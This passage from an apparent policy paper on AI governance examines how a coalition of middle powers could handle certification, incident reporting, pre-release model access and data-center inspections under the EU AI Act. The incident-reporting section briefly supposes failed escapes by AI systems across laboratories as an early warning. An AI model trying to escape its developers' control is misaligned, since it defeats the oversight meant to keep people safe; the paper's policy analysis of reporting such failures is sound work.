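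Later writers, whose arguments Schwab and colleagues summarize, disagree about whether market access changes the models themselves. Christoph (2026) argues that the EU's privacy law spread abroad because companies rebuilt their data systems and had no reason to maintain a second, weaker version, whereas an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe. Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code will find it cheaper to maintain one safe version than two versions.

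Christoph allows an exception for frontier models, where rules might require changes to the model, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks. Whether a company can confine a rule's effects to Europe probably depends on the rule. It can easily do so with a report on training data, but would find it much harder with a safeguard against helping people build biological weapons, which it has to test and maintain wherever it operates. Certification would therefore have more effect if it covered safeguards inside the model than if it covered paperwork.

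*Brokerage in the Black Box* gives another reason to think certifiers will become more influential. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its outputs, so regulators have to rely on tests, audits and records, much as drug regulators approve medicines based on trials without knowing exactly how the medicines work. Countries with trusted testers, such as Singapore or South Korea, could gain influence without building frontier models. But drug regulators can also keep untested medicines off the market, and a tester without that power depends on somebody else to give developers a reason to seek its certificate.

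### Incident reports

A central body that collected incident reports would need companies to disclose failures they could often keep quiet. The EU already gets some of this information by law. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, although both OpenAI and the victim are American.

The earlier example assumed that incident reporting would keep only 40% of its value without the United States and China. That figure may be too low for American companies that sell in Europe, but too high for Chinese developers that publish a model's weights and have no European office, because the EU would have much less leverage over those developers.

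The AI Office can't simply forward what it receives to an international body, because the Act protects trade secrets. But the Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan could start with such agreements and have a small secretariat compare reports. Japan, for example, would then learn about failures that companies had to disclose only under European law.

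This body could also collect reports that existing laws miss. Gomez and colleagues, cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared the EU's rules with California's SB 53 and found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. A series of failed escapes by AI systems in different laboratories might be the best warning anyone gets. Most of these reports would probably have to be voluntary, and companies would be more willing to make them if the secretariat removed their names and regulators promised not to use the reports against them.

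### Access to models by consent and by law

Evaluating a model before its release requires the developer's cooperation, which the UK AI Security Institute has obtained even for a model withheld from the public. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release because of its hacking skills. It gave access to 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organizations. It also gave access to the institute, which published an evaluation of the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks in April, according to Chatham House.

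The institute could not demand access, but it had skilled staff and a record of working with developers. Its evaluation gave other governments independent evidence about a model that most of them could not use. Anthropic later offered the EU access after talks, and OpenAI gave the Commission access to a similar model of its own, but most other countries got access to neither.

So testing with the companies' consent produced real information, but the companies decided who received it and when. A common body could improve the members' position by offering developers one set of skilled testers in place of twenty separate requests. It might also share results with poorer members that no company would bother to approach. It would still need the companies' goodwill, which could make it reluctant to publish a damaging result.

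The EU's law removes some of this dependence. Virkkunen said that access to models would become mandatory where necessary from August, and the Act allows the Commission to ask for source code as well as ordinary use of a model. A coalition that combined the EU's legal power with the United Kingdom's better-known testers would be considerably stronger than either alone. Its authority would cover models on the European market, but it would still need an American company's consent for access to a model that has never left the company's servers and, after the June order, perhaps the US government's consent too.

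Inspecting data centers raises the same problem. A coalition could send inspectors to the EU's planned computing centers, to Noetra's, and to any site that an American company runs on members' territory. These inspections would be useful practice and would let members prove that they follow their own rules, but they would miss most of the world's large training runs.

A coalition has the least power to limit development. It can cap training at home, but few companies there are near the frontier. It could slow development abroad only by restricting the supply of memory or machines, which would slow safe and unsafe projects alike and almost certainly bring retaliation. Losing the coalition's customers would not be enough to stop a developer, as the example of the three rules showed.

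### Leaving room for late joiners

A coalition could build a body for assessment, standards and some incident reporting, and hope that the United States and China join later. Great powers joined past bodies when membership offered them something and demanded little of them. The founders can make joining easier by letting countries take part in one function at a time. The United States might exchange incident reports long before it would accept certification, and a treaty that required both would keep it out of incident reporting too.

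American and Chinese testers could also take part before their governments join. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. In July a Chinese government research academy invited organizations worldwide to pool their testing methods. If the coalition's body accepted test results from any laboratory that met a published standard, an American company could meet the body's requirements with a test done in the United States. The US government would not have to sign anything, and if it later joined, American companies would have little to change.

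Newcomers also need a chance to change what the founders wrote. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is open to countries outside Europe, and eleven of them helped negotiate it. None of the eleven was from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after it had finished the text. A coalition could avoid this by scheduling a full review after perhaps three years and giving countries that join before then an equal vote in it.

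Going further and weakening the rules in advance to please Washington would be risky. The founders of the seabed authority did this, and the United States still did not join. Founders give up almost nothing by reserving a council seat for an absent country, but a reserved veto would give that country control over the body before it had accepted any obligation, and would make every later improvement harder.

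The body could still become one more rival. Its staff would want to keep their jobs and its host city would want to keep the headquarters, but commercial interests would probably do more damage. Brookings recommends that middle powers use binding public procurement to give their own AI suppliers a guaranteed market. That may be sensible industrial policy, but if the same organization also certified safety, those suppliers would have a strong reason to lobby for tests that American and Chinese companies could not pass. Washington would then have some grounds for calling the body a trade barrier, and Beijing would have a reason to offer WAICO's members a certificate of their own.

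The founders could keep procurement in a separate agreement and write the tests through ISO and IEC, where American and Chinese experts already work. They would also have to close or merge some existing bodies or reporting systems to avoid making the fragmentation worse. In the summer of 2026 alone, governments founded WAICO, expanded Pax Silica and joined a new AI for Good Global Commission of about 44 leaders, officials and executives. If the EU, Britain and Japan each kept their own reporting system and added a common one, developers would have to report the same incident four times.
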